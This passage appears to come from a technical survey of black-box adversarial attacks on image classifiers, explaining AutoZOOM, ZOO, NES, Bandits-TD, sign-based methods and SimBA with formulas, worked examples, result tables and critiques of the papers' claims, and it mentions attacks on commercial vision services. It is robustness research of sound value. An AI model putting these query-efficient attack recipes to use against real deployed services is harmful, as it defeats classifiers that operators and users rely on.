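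The choice of b probably made little difference in practice, because all the attacks in the paper used ADAM, whose steps barely change when every gradient estimate is multiplied by the same factor.

### Why poor estimates are enough

With b = 1, the estimate is the part of the true gradient that lies along u. A short plain step against it cannot raise the loss, because the change in the loss is proportional to minus the square of the slope along u. But with 3,072 values to change, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient (the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√3,072, or 1/55), so the step lowers the loss on average by only 1/3,072 as much as a step against the full gradient would.

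Many such steps still make progress because their useful parts point the same way, while their errors point in random directions and partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same for T steps, the useful movement would grow in proportion to T and the sideways movement only in proportion to √T. The two would be equally long after about 3,072 steps, or 6,144 queries. This is only a rough guide, because in a real attack the gradient changes as the image does. ADAM also averages recent estimates before each step, which removes some of the error.

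The sideways movement is not free, however. It barely affects the loss, but it makes the perturbation larger.

This way of estimating gradients has a poor reputation in general-purpose optimisation. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out that a method with one random direction per step must take steps d times smaller than a method with an accurate gradient, so it needs d times as many steps. They show that it takes at least d random directions to match the accuracy of measuring each value separately. They conclude that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage in standard algorithms.

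An attack can tolerate much worse gradients than those algorithms can, because it only has to bring the margin to zero once. AutoZOOM's untargeted attacks on ImageNet first succeeded after 1,695 queries on average, fewer than the 3,073 needed to estimate one full gradient for 3,072 values, even with one-sided differences.

### Two phases and a changing weight

Until it first succeeds, AutoZOOM uses one random direction per iteration, which takes two queries. It then tries to shrink the perturbation without losing the new label. Sideways movement does more damage at this stage, so the attack increases q, the number of random directions per iteration. With q = 4, an iteration takes five queries. In the ImageNet tests, a q above 1 led to smaller final perturbations, but raising it beyond 4 brought little further improvement. IBM's summary, *Efficient adversarial robustness evaluation of AI models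 with limited access* (2019), describes the second phase as a way to make the altered image more realistic.

The weight λ changes during the attack as well. Every 1,000 iterations on ImageNet, or every 100 on smaller images, the attack multiplies λ by 10 if it has never succeeded and halves it if it has. At the first success it also resets λ to its starting value and clears ADAM's stored averages. An ImageNet attack starts with λ = 10, so if it has not succeeded after 3,000 iterations, λ is 10,000. By then the size of the perturbation contributes little to the sum, so the attack mainly tries to change the label. Chen and colleagues kept λ at 10 throughout their ImageNet runs.

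### Two ways to enlarge a small perturbation

Like ZOO, AutoZOOM searches over low-resolution perturbations and enlarges them to the size of the image, using a function that Tu and colleagues call the decoder. The simpler decoder is ZOO's bilinear resizer. On ImageNet it starts from a 32 × 32 × 3 grid, so the attack dimension is 3,072, or 1.15% of the values in the full image.

The other decoder is the second half of an autoencoder. The first half, the encoder, compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. The network is trained offline, without querying the target model, to minimise the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The attack then discards the encoder and searches over the numbers that go into the decoder.

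To explain why a network that reconstructs photographs might help produce perturbations, Tu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a successful perturbation often contains a faint pattern resembling the target class. A decoder that has learned the shapes in real images may be able to draw such patterns from a few numbers, whereas a resizer can only produce smooth blotches. Tu and colleagues offer this as motivation but do not test it directly.

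The paper describes the autoencoder's training images as unlabelled and different from both the target model's training data and the attacked images. For ImageNet, though, Tu and colleagues picked ten classes at random and took all the attacked images and target labels from them. They then trained the autoencoder on about 9,000 images from the same classes, so the decoder specialised in the kinds of object that the attack had to hide or imitate. An attacker who wanted to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a more general autoencoder, which might not work as well.

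### Results

The main test used 50 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, each with a random target class. ZOO ran for up to 20,000 iterations of 256 queries each, or 5.12 million queries. AutoZOOM ran for up to 100,000 iterations of two queries each, or 200,000 queries. In the table, "distortion" is the L2 distortion per pixel when the attack first succeeded.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean distortion |
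|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO with resizer | 76% | 2,226,405 | 0.0000425 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 0.000172 |
| AutoZOOM with resizer | 100% | 14,229 | 0.000126 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 0.000136 |

AutoZOOM with the resizer reduced the mean query count by a factor of 156. The comparison slightly favors ZOO, because ZOO's mean covers only the 38 photographs on which it succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 14,229 queries would cost about $28, compared with more than $5,000 for ZOO's average.

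The true success rate could be somewhat below 100%, since only 50 images were tested. If it were 94%, all 50 attacks would still succeed about one time in twenty. But the difference from ZOO's 76% is too large for chance to explain.

The reductions in queries on other tests were also large. The next table shows the mean number of queries to the first success, with a starting λ of 10 throughout.

| Test | ZOO with resizer | AutoZOOM with resizer | AutoZOOM with autoencoder |
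|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 13,325 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 10,015 | 624 | 259 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 7,857 | 99 | – |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 3,958 | 86 | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 271,628 | 1,695 | – |

Every attack had a success rate of at least 97% on the two smaller datasets, so the improvement there was almost entirely in the number of queries. In the untargeted ImageNet test, ZOO succeeded on 94% of the images and AutoZOOM on all of them.

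### Where the saving came from

AutoZOOM changed the estimator and offered a new decoder, and most of the gain in the four targeted ImageNet runs came with the new estimator. Switching from ZOO's estimates to random directions reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 156 with the resizer and 117 with the autoencoder. Switching from the resizer to the autoencoder reduced it by 29% for ZOO but only 5% for AutoZOOM. Dimension reduction cannot explain AutoZOOM's lead over ZOO in these runs, because ZOO was already searching the same 3,072 values.

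A random direction is no more informative than a randomly chosen pixel value. On average, each captures 1/d of the squared length of the gradient, and each takes two queries.

ZOO and AutoZOOM needed roughly the same number of updates, but each update took 256 queries in ZOO and two in AutoZOOM, which helps explain the difference in total queries. ZOO's 2,226,405 queries correspond to about 8,700 iterations, and AutoZOOM's 14,229 to about 7,100. In the untargeted test, the figures are about 1,060 and 850. ZOO's extra queries made its slope estimates more accurate than the attack required. By its average first success, it had measured the slope for each of the 3,072 values about 360 times.

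The step size is part of the reason. Both attacks used ADAM with a step size of 0.002. Suppose all 3,072 slopes have the same size s. With two queries, ZOO moves one value by about 0.002 in the right direction, which lowers the loss by 0.002 · s. AutoZOOM moves all 3,072 values. Most of that movement is noise, but on average each value moves in the right direction by about 1/55 of 0.002, and together these changes lower the loss by about 55 times as much as ZOO's single change. ZOO could in principle compensate by taking steps 55 times as large, but these would change individual pixel values by 0.11, more than a tenth of the brightness range, and a slope measured over a distance of 0.0001 is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. AutoZOOM can move further while changing each value only slightly, because it spreads its steps over the whole image.

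A factor of 55 is still well short of 156. Some of the remainder may come from the schedule for λ, which Tu and colleagues set in iterations for all the attacks. In an unsuccessful attack on ImageNet, λ therefore increased tenfold every 256,000 queries with ZOO and every 2,000 with AutoZOOM. The weight clearly matters, since raising ZOO's starting λ from 0.1 to 10 on MNIST cut its mean from 35,738 queries to 13,325 with no change to the estimator. Tu and colleagues did not try ZOO with more frequent increases on ImageNet, so the factor of 156 measures the gain from the whole AutoZOOM procedure and slightly overstates what random directions contribute alone.

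How much the autoencoder helps AutoZOOM depends on the dataset. With λ starting at 10, it reduced queries by 58% on CIFAR-10, 17% on MNIST and 5% on ImageNet. The ImageNet autoencoder was trained on the right ten classes, so a general attacker would probably save less. Tu and colleagues recommend the resizer as the practical choice for testing a model, because it needs no training and the autoencoder's advantage is sometimes marginal.

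### The size of the perturbations

Tu and colleagues claim in their abstract that AutoZOOM saves queries without sacrificing visual quality. The MNIST results support this. With λ starting at 10, AutoZOOM's mean distortion at first success was 0.00467 with either decoder, slightly below ZOO's 0.00485. On CIFAR-10, however, AutoZOOM's distortion was 13% higher than ZOO's with the resizer and 43% higher with the autoencoder.

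On ImageNet, the claim does not hold when the attack first succeeds. In the targeted test, AutoZOOM's distortion at that point was about three times ZOO's with either decoder. Sideways movement is a likely cause, since ZOO had measured every value hundreds of times and AutoZOOM had taken only about 7,100 rough steps. The autoencoder also matters, since adding it to ZOO quadrupled the distortion. A threefold difference may well be invisible when both perturbations are this small, but the paper supports its claim only with example images and distortion figures and does not report a test on viewers.

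To compare the attacks at equal quality, Tu and colleagues also count the queries each one needs to bring the distortion below a common threshold. In the targeted ImageNet test, where the threshold is 0.0002, AutoZOOM with the resizer needed 15,064 queries and ZOO needed 2,296,294. But the threshold is nearly five times ZOO's mean distortion of 0.0000425, and AutoZOOM's mean is also below it. Most images evidently met the condition as soon as the attack succeeded, so the test is little help in estimating how many queries AutoZOOM would need to match ZOO's smaller perturbations, and the tables don't include that number.

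The untargeted ImageNet test used a stricter threshold of 0.00005. Refining the perturbations to meet it raised AutoZOOM's mean query count from 1,695 at first success to 4,639. ZOO's mean rose proportionally less, from 271,628 to 334,902, so AutoZOOM's advantage fell from a factor of 160 to a factor of 72. ZOO's perturbations at first success were only slightly smaller than AutoZOOM's in this test, which makes it the better evidence that AutoZOOM needs far fewer queries for similar quality. Among successful attacks, 94% of AutoZOOM's and 91% of ZOO's met the threshold.

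The paper reports that AutoZOOM saves at least 93% of queries on all three datasets, both at first success and at equal distortion. That figure is slightly too strong, even though the baseline on the small images is ZOO at its slowest setting, a starting λ of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM with the resizer and the same starting λ saved only 92% at first success. On MNIST, AutoZOOM with the autoencoder and a starting λ of 10 took 4,855 queries to reach the distortion threshold, 90% fewer than the baseline's 47,343.

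### Query cost and the attack dimension

AutoZOOM needed the smaller search space to succeed on ImageNet, although the smaller space does not explain its lead over ZOO. When Tu and colleagues ran the same attack on the full image, with no decoder, it failed to find a targeted adversarial image within 200,000 queries, about 15 times the average number needed with the autoencoder.

In theory, the number of iterations needed depends strongly on the dimension d. For convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, the remaining error after T iterations shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), so doubling d doubles the iterations needed to reach the same error. Duchi and colleagues proved that the factor of √d is essentially unavoidable in general for methods that learn only from pairs of loss values. A classifier's loss is not convex, but Tu and colleagues cite a similar rate for non-convex problems.

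The full image has 87 times as many values as the 32 × 32 space. If the number of queries grew in proportion, AutoZOOM's average would rise from 13,525 to about 1.2 million, so the theory would lead us to expect a failure at 200,000 queries.

The effect was much weaker on the small images. The decoder reduced the number of values by a factor of 4 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, but it cut the number of queries by only 35–40%, a factor of about 1.6. One likely reason is that a smaller space also excludes useful changes. If the gradient contains a lot of fine detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, each step makes less progress, which offsets part of the gain from having fewer values. A large photograph probably loses less in this way because its neighbouring pixels are more alike.

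AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 targeted images in a 32 × 32 space, which suggests that a space of this size is big enough for most photographs. ZOO's untargeted attack on the bagel photograph failed in a space of the same size, but the obstacle may have been the limit of 1,500 iterations rather than the size of the space. Tu and colleagues also successfully attacked a bagel image with "grand piano" as the target.

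Reducing the image to a coarse grid is one way to avoid the dependence on dimension. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) describes methods that instead assume the gradient is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are nonzero. The number of queries then grows mainly with the number of nonzero entries and only slowly with the total number of entries. ZOO's importance sampling used a looser version of this idea by favouring the regions of the image that had already changed most.

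Choosing better directions might also improve AutoZOOM, which draws them without using any information it has gathered about the gradient. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) tested directions that align with the gradient and found that, on synthetic functions, they consistently gave better estimates than random ones when the gradient was known exactly. An attacker doesn't have the exact gradient, so the benefit would depend on guessing it well enough from earlier queries or another model.

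## Later gradient estimators: NES, bandits and sign methods

Some months before AutoZOOM, Ilyas and Engstrom's group described a similar attack, NES, in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017). Both attacks replace ZOO's pixel-by-pixel slopes with slopes along random directions. NES stands for natural evolution strategies, an older technique for optimising a function without its gradient. It estimates how the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of the image changes as the cloud moves.

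### NES beside AutoZOOM

Written for the same loss f, the two estimators look much alike:

AutoZOOM: ĝ = (b/q) · Σ ( f(x + βu_i) − f(x) ) / β · u_i

NES: ĝ = (1/m) · Σ ( f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i) ) / 2σ · u_i

AutoZOOM draws q directions of length 1, while NES draws m directions with entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An NES direction covering all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image therefore has a length of about 518. With σ = 0.001, a test image typically differs from the current one by 0.001 per value, or a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale. This change is about 170 times AutoZOOM's, but saving the image as an 8-bit file would still erase most of it.

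Like ZOO, NES measures every slope on both sides of the current image. Suppose the loss at a distance s along some direction is 5 − 2s + 3s², so the true slope at the current image is −2. With a test distance of 0.1, AutoZOOM's one-sided formula gives (4.83 − 5) / 0.1 = −1.7, while the paired formula used by ZOO and NES gives (4.83 − 5.23) / 0.2 = −2. The paired formula requires a second query for every direction.

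With directions this long, NES's scaling amounts to b = d in AutoZOOM's formula. But the attack then throws the scale away and keeps only the signs:

x ← clip( x − η · sign(ĝ) )

Each step moves every value up or down by η = 0.01, then clips it to within ε = 0.05 of the original. Five steps in the same direction take a value to that limit. The attack has no distance to minimise and no weight λ to adjust, and it stops at its first success. It also doesn't need ZOO's logarithm. The pseudocode estimates the gradient of the target class's raw score, and taking the logarithm of that score would multiply the whole gradient by a positive number, leaving its signs unchanged.

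Ilyas and colleagues set the population size to 50. This means 50 test images in their formula but 50 pairs of test images in their pseudocode, so a step takes either 50 or 100 queries, compared with two in AutoZOOM's first phase.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" tested NES on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, a random target class for each, a norm limit of 0.05 and a budget of one million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The paper doesn't report a mean, and a few very long attacks could raise the mean well above the median. The result therefore doesn't show that NES needed fewer queries than AutoZOOM, which had a mean of about 14,000. The paper also claims that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO, but acknowledges that the two can't be compared directly because they use different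 norms.

NES achieved this while searching the full image, where AutoZOOM had found nothing in 200,000 queries. The norm limit probably explains much of the difference. In 11,550 queries NES measures 5,775 directions, which capture only about 2% of the gradient's squared length. If the gradient stayed fixed, roughly an eighth of the final perturbation's length would lie along it. But a change of 0.05 in every value has an L2 norm of 26, so the useful part could still have a norm of about 3. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed a mean norm of only 0.373 for untargeted attacks on the same network. A targeted attack needs more, but NES can succeed even if most of its perturbation is useless, whereas AutoZOOM is penalised for any distance it adds.

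Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to models that return less information. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class, which already has the right label, and clips it to within 0.5 of the original image. It then alternates between tightening that limit, as far as the label allows, and using NES to raise the target's score again. This succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. For an attacker who sees only labels, they replaced the score with a measure of how well the target label survives random noise, estimated from 50 noisy copies. That version succeeded on 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. (The same paper describes an attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision.)

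### Bandits-TD: carrying the estimate forward

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and Engstrom, with Aleksander Mądry, asked whether any estimator could do much better than NES. A hundred measured slopes are far too few to determine the gradient's 268,203 components. Least squares, a standard method for such problems, gives the smallest gradient that fits all the measurements. They argue that this is the best estimate for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient, and that NES gives almost the same one.

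The second claim is right, because random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, and for perpendicular directions of equal length the two estimates agree up to scale. But the paper's bound is too loose to show this. For 100 queries, it allows the two estimates' inner products with the true gradient g to differ by up to 1.25‖g‖², although they can never differ by more than ‖g‖² in that direction.

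So an attacker who wants to beat NES has to know something about the gradient beforehand. Sparsity, which ZORO relies on, doesn't seem to help here. *Prior Convictions* looked for it in Inception-v3's gradients, both in the pixel values and after two kinds of transformation, and found no significant amount. It did find two other regularities:

- Successive gradients are alike. Along the path of a NES attack, the cosine of the angle between one gradient and the next was typically about 0.9.
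- Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Averaging the gradient over square tiles left it pointing in much the same direction, even when the tiles were large.

Bandits-TD uses both time-dependent (T) and data-dependent (D) priors. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient, with one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the attack dimension to about 7,500. The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a learner picks an action in each round and finds out only how well that action did.

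The attack is untargeted and tries to raise L, the negative logarithm of the true class's score. In each round it moves the image a short way along v and draws a random direction u. It then sends two test images, one shifted along v + δu and the other along v − δu, and corrects v according to which has the higher loss:

v ← v + η · ( L(x + γ(v + δu)) − L(x + γ(v − δu)) ) / δγ · u

(The printed pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would turn v away from the gradient.)

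In this example, the attack uses the paper's L2 settings, γ = δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, on an image with only two values. The true gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.1, 0.3), so a step along v would slightly lower the loss. The attack draws u = (0.8, 0.6). The test image along v + δu lowers the loss by 0.0009, and the one along v − δu lowers it by 0.0011. The difference of 0.0002, divided by δγ = 0.0001, is 2. The attack therefore adds 0.1 × 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.16, 0.12) to v, which becomes (0.26, 0.42). A step along v would now slightly raise the loss. NES would have used many more queries for one estimate, taken its step, and started the next estimate from scratch.

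The bandit method is more similar to AutoZOOM than it looks. Where the loss is nearly linear, v cancels out of the difference in the formula above, so v is in effect a running sum of random-direction estimates. ADAM's running average plays a similar role in AutoZOOM, and the 32 × 32 resizer is also based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels should change together. *Prior Convictions* compares its attack only with NES and gives no results for NES with tiles, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on the bandit method.

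The comparison used Inception-v3, 10,000 randomly selected images and a budget of 10,000 queries. The norm limits were 0.05 for L∞ and 5 for L2, according to *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), which reuses them. The mean query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Success, L∞ | Mean queries, L∞ | Success, L2 | Mean queries, L2 |
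|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandits-TD | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

Under the L∞ limit, carrying the estimate forward halved the number of failures, and adding the tiles more than halved it again. Under the L2 limit, most of the improvement came from the tiles. On the images that NES also solved, Bandits-TD needed 703 queries instead of 1,735 under L∞ (a factor of 2.5) and 999 instead of 2,938 under L2 (a factor of 2.9). The paper's text gives a factor of five for L2, which its table doesn't support.

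Bandits-TD mostly kept its advantage over NES on two other networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, without new tuning. The exception was VGG16 under L2, where Bandits-TD failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%.

### Estimating only the signs

An L∞ attack that moves every value by the same amount uses only the sign of each slope, and it can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. *Prior Convictions* tested this on ImageNet images with a single step of 0.05 per value, setting a random 20% of the signs correctly and choosing the rest by coin flip. Since half the coin flips come out right, about 60% of the signs were correct, and the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

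Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), two of whom had worked on AutoZOOM, built an optimiser on this principle in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*. Their method, ZO-signSGD, averages one-sided slopes over several random directions and steps along the signs of the result. Taking signs limits the damage from a wildly wrong entry, because that entry moves its pixel no further than any other. But a value with almost no slope also moves by a full step, so the method hovers near a solution instead of settling on it. In theory, ZO-signSGD needs √d times as many iterations as the same method with true gradients, which is about 518 times as many for a full Inception-v3 image.

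NES with its sign step is nearly the same attack as ZO-signSGD, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a projected version of ZO-signSGD in their primer on zeroth-order optimisation. The original ZO-signSGD experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figures come from tests by others. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) reports success rates of 89.4%, 92.2% and 97.8% on three ImageNet networks under L∞, with mean query counts of 927, 887 and 687.

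Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter guesses a sign for every value in the image, without estimating a slope. It shifts each value by ε in the direction of its sign and measures the loss. Then it flips all the signs and keeps the change only if the loss is at least as high as the best so far. It repeats this test on the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values.

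Suppose an image has four values, the limit is 0.05, and the gradient of the loss, which the attacker can't see, is (3, −1, −2, 1). The last column of the table shows the attack's signs after each test.

| Test | Signs tried | Change in loss | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | + + + + | +0.05 | + + + + |
| Flip all | − − − − | −0.05 | + + + + |
| Flip first half | − − + + | −0.15 | + + + + |
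| Flip second half | + + − − | +0.15 | + + − − |
| Flip value 1 | − + − − | −0.15 | + + − − |
| Flip value 2 | + − − − | +0.25 | + − − − |
| Flip value 3 | + − + − | +0.05 | + − − − |
| Flip value 4 | + − − + | +0.35 | + − − + |

After eight queries all four signs match the gradient, and no other choice within the limit could raise the loss further if the loss is linear. Flipping the second half corrected value 3 and spoiled value 4. The attack kept the flip because value 3 has the steeper slope, and repaired value 4 at the end. (The pseudocode differs slightly, since it always accepts the first flip of the whole image.)

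Testing the four values one by one would have taken only five queries. Testing in blocks helps when the attack can stop early, as it nearly always can on a large image. A complete pass over Inception-v3's input would take roughly 536,000 queries, and even if each query revealed how many signs were wrong, an attacker would need at least 14,900 to find them all. SignHunter's successful attacks took 579 queries on average, at which point it was still testing blocks of about 524 values. Each test image is also a candidate adversarial image, with its perturbation already at the norm limit. Because the test changes are almost 13 steps on the 0–255 scale, rounding to 8 bits should barely affect them, unlike the smaller test changes in ZOO, AutoZOOM and NES.

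MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity* also stresses that SignHunter chooses each query based on the results of earlier ones instead of sampling at random.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared four attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images, a budget of 10,000 queries and the norm limits from *Prior Convictions*. In the table, "all" is the approximate mean number of queries, counting each failed attack as 10,000, calculated with a formula from their paper.

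| Attack | Success, L∞ | Mean queries, L∞ (all) | Success, L2 | Mean queries, L2 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 98% | 579 (800) | 77% | 1,986 (3,800) |
| Bandits-TD | 93% | 1,010 (1,600) | 89% | 1,636 (2,600) |
| ZO-signSGD | 77% | 1,055 (3,100) | 48% | 931 (5,600) |
| NES | 74% | 1,536 (3,700) | 58% | 1,394 (5,000) |

SignHunter is clearly the best of the four under L∞, but it loses to Bandits-TD under L2. SignHunter has to change every value in the image by the same amount, so an L2 limit of 5 allows a change of only 0.0097 per value, about a fifth of the L∞ limit. Bandits-TD can make larger changes where the gradient is larger. ZO-signSGD has the lowest mean query count under L2, at 931, largely because the mean covers only successful attacks and ZO-signSGD failed on more than half of the images.

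Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks themselves, on an artificial loss function, after the published settings performed poorly for them. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, their tuned version of Bandits-TD failed on 95% of images while plain NES failed on 37%, which makes the tuning look doubtful. This weakens the abstract's claim of 3.8 times fewer failures, which averages over datasets. Their ImageNet results for Bandits-TD and NES under L∞ are close to those in *Prior Convictions*, so that comparison is more trustworthy. The published version of their paper, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), repeats the ImageNet mean of 579.

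### Variations on the same estimate

Bhagoji, He and colleagues had tried grouping values in 2017. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe the attack as sorting the values into random groups, or projecting the image onto its main patterns of variation, before estimating any gradient. This limits the number of queries. Groups of 100, for example, would reduce 268,203 slopes to 2,683, which would take 5,366 queries at two per slope. But a random group mixes values that should rise with values that should fall, so their slopes partly cancel. This is less of a problem with the tiles of Bandits-TD, because neighbouring pixels tend to need changes in the same direction.

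*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a much older method. Like NES, SPSA measures opposite pairs, but every entry of a direction is +1 or −1. This is because SPSA divides the measured difference by each entry, and a Gaussian entry can be so close to zero that the result becomes extremely large. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, as NES does, so in practice the two estimates differ only in how they draw directions. The paper reports that SPSA reliably produced adversarial images, but it treats the choice of gradient-free optimiser as relatively unimportant because its purpose was to test defences, and any successful attack is evidence of a weakness.

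NES samples noisy copies of an image only to estimate a gradient. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for a probability distribution around the original image from which almost any sample is adversarial. Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on two undefended networks and 13 defended ones, and report that it beat the best earlier attacks, including white-box ones, in most cases.

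*ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which shares authors with AutoZOOM, changes the optimiser. It feeds AutoZOOM's one-direction estimate, with b = d, to a variant of ADAM. The average in this variant's denominator can grow but never shrink, so one small estimate can't suddenly produce a large step. If the optimiser gives past estimates no weight and drops that rule, it becomes ZO-signSGD.

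They also found that ADAM can get stuck when it is combined with a constraint. One example is minimising −2x₁ − x₂ while keeping x₁ + x₂ between −1 and 1, starting from (0.5, 0.5). A sign step raises both values equally, and ordinary projection to the nearest allowed point brings them back to where they started, although raising x₁ and lowering x₂ would reduce the loss. They fix this by measuring distance in the projection with the same weights that ADAM uses to scale its steps. For an L∞ limit the two projections are identical, since each value is clipped on its own, so the problem matters mainly for other constraints such as the L2 norm.

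The ZO-AdaMM abstract reports that the method converges faster to accurate solutions on ImageNet than six other zeroth-order methods. The results are more mixed in Liu and colleagues' primer, which compares attacks on Inception-v3 using five ImageNet images. ZO-AdaMM needed the smallest perturbations, but ZO-PSGD, a plain projected method, typically reached its first successful attack sooner.

Another line of work, ZO-ADMM, adapts the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to estimated gradients. ADMM is an operator-splitting method, which divides a problem into parts and solves them in turn. An attack can use one copy of the perturbation for the norm and the valid pixel range, which requires no queries, and a second copy for the classifier's loss, which requires them. A penalty then reduces the difference between the two copies.

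### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced ZoAR, which aims to reduce the random error in gradient estimates. With ZO-AdaMM's update rule, ZoAR reached a successful attack 5.92 times as fast as a baseline the paper calls "Vanilla ZOO", measured in iterations rather than queries. The target was a small network trained on MNIST, so the result is weak evidence of how ZoAR would perform on ImageNet.

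Newer work still regularly uses the attacks from 2018 to 2020 as components. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds an attack around an image generator and takes gradient information from six existing methods, including NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits and SignHunter. Two defence papers, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), still divide score-based attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that search at random. SignHunter does not fit neatly into either group, because it aims to recover the signs of the gradient but, like random search, tries a change and keeps it if the loss improves.

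## Search without gradients: SimBA, Parsimonious and Square Attack

Several attacks from 2018 to 2020 rely almost entirely on the rule SignHunter uses to flip its blocks of signs. The attacker proposes a change, sends the changed image, keeps the change if the loss falls, then repeats. These attacks never estimate a gradient, so they need no optimiser such as ADAM.

### Why trying a change can beat measuring a slope

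Attacks that estimate gradients use most of their queries on test images that are unlikely to succeed. NES, for example, uses 50 or 100 of them per step. In a search, every test image is a candidate for the next step, and the attack updates the current image whenever a candidate succeeds.

Under an L∞ limit, the attacker also needs less information. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, with slope g_i for value i. The attacker wants the changes δ_i between −ε and ε that minimise the sum of g_i·δ_i. Each term can be minimised separately by setting δ_i to −ε if g_i is positive and +ε if it is negative, so the attacker needs only the sign of each slope, not its size. The best perturbation is therefore at a corner of the allowed region, with every δ_i at one of its two limits.

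Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, checked whether this holds for real networks, whose losses are not linear. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and clips the result to the norm limit. On CIFAR-10 images, most of the changes PGD converged to were +ε or −ε, and results on ImageNet were similar. An L∞ attack can therefore search only the corners, choosing a sign for each value. Under an L2 limit, signs aren't enough, because the best perturbation of a linear loss is proportional to the gradient and so also depends on the sizes of the slopes.

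An Inception-v3 image still has 2 to the power of 268,203 corners, so the attack depends on proposing good changes. Flipping a single value has very little effect, and the effects of flipping many scattered values mostly cancel out. Most of the searches therefore change neighbouring pixels together in blocks, squares or smooth patterns, as Bandits-TD does with its tiles.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

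SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", is the simplest of these methods. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, implemented it in under 20 lines of code. The attacker chooses a set of directions and a step size s in advance. An untargeted attack then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Send the image with s·q added. If the score of the true class falls, keep the change.
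3. Otherwise, send the image with s·q subtracted, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither helps, discard the direction.

If exactly one sign of each direction lowered the score and the attacker guessed which to try first, each direction would take 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update.

In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. This is close to ZOO's coordinate search, except that the change being tested is also the update. Each change shifts the value by 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0–255 scale.

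The second version, SimBA-DCT, uses wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform as its directions. The transform represents an image as a sum of these patterns, each with a different frequency. The attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another thirty-second whenever it has tried them all. These broad patterns are more likely to lower the true class's score. For an ImageNet image on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered that score for 98% of the wave patterns but only 73% of the single pixel values.

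The wave patterns are less practical if the service accepts only 8-bit images. On a 224 × 224 image, a step of 0.2 along one pattern changes each pixel value by at most about 0.0018. That is less than half a level on the 0–255 scale, so rounding would erase the first change.

### The L2 bound

The directions in both versions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. This makes the size of the perturbation easy to calculate. Write α_t for the amount that the attack adds along direction q_t, which is s, −s or 0. The perturbation is

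δ = Σ_t α_t · q_t

and its squared length is

‖δ‖₂² = Σ_t Σ_u α_t · α_u · (q_t · q_u)

The product q_t · q_u is 1 when t and u are the same and 0 otherwise, so only the terms α_t² remain. Each accepted step contributes s², and each discarded direction contributes nothing. After k accepted steps,

‖δ‖₂ = s · √k

With s = 0.2, for example, 400 accepted steps give a norm of 4. Clipping pixel values to the valid range can only reduce this norm. If the attacker halves the step size, four times as many steps fit within the same norm. Each step lowers the score about half as much, so the total reduction roughly doubles, but the attack needs about four times as many queries.

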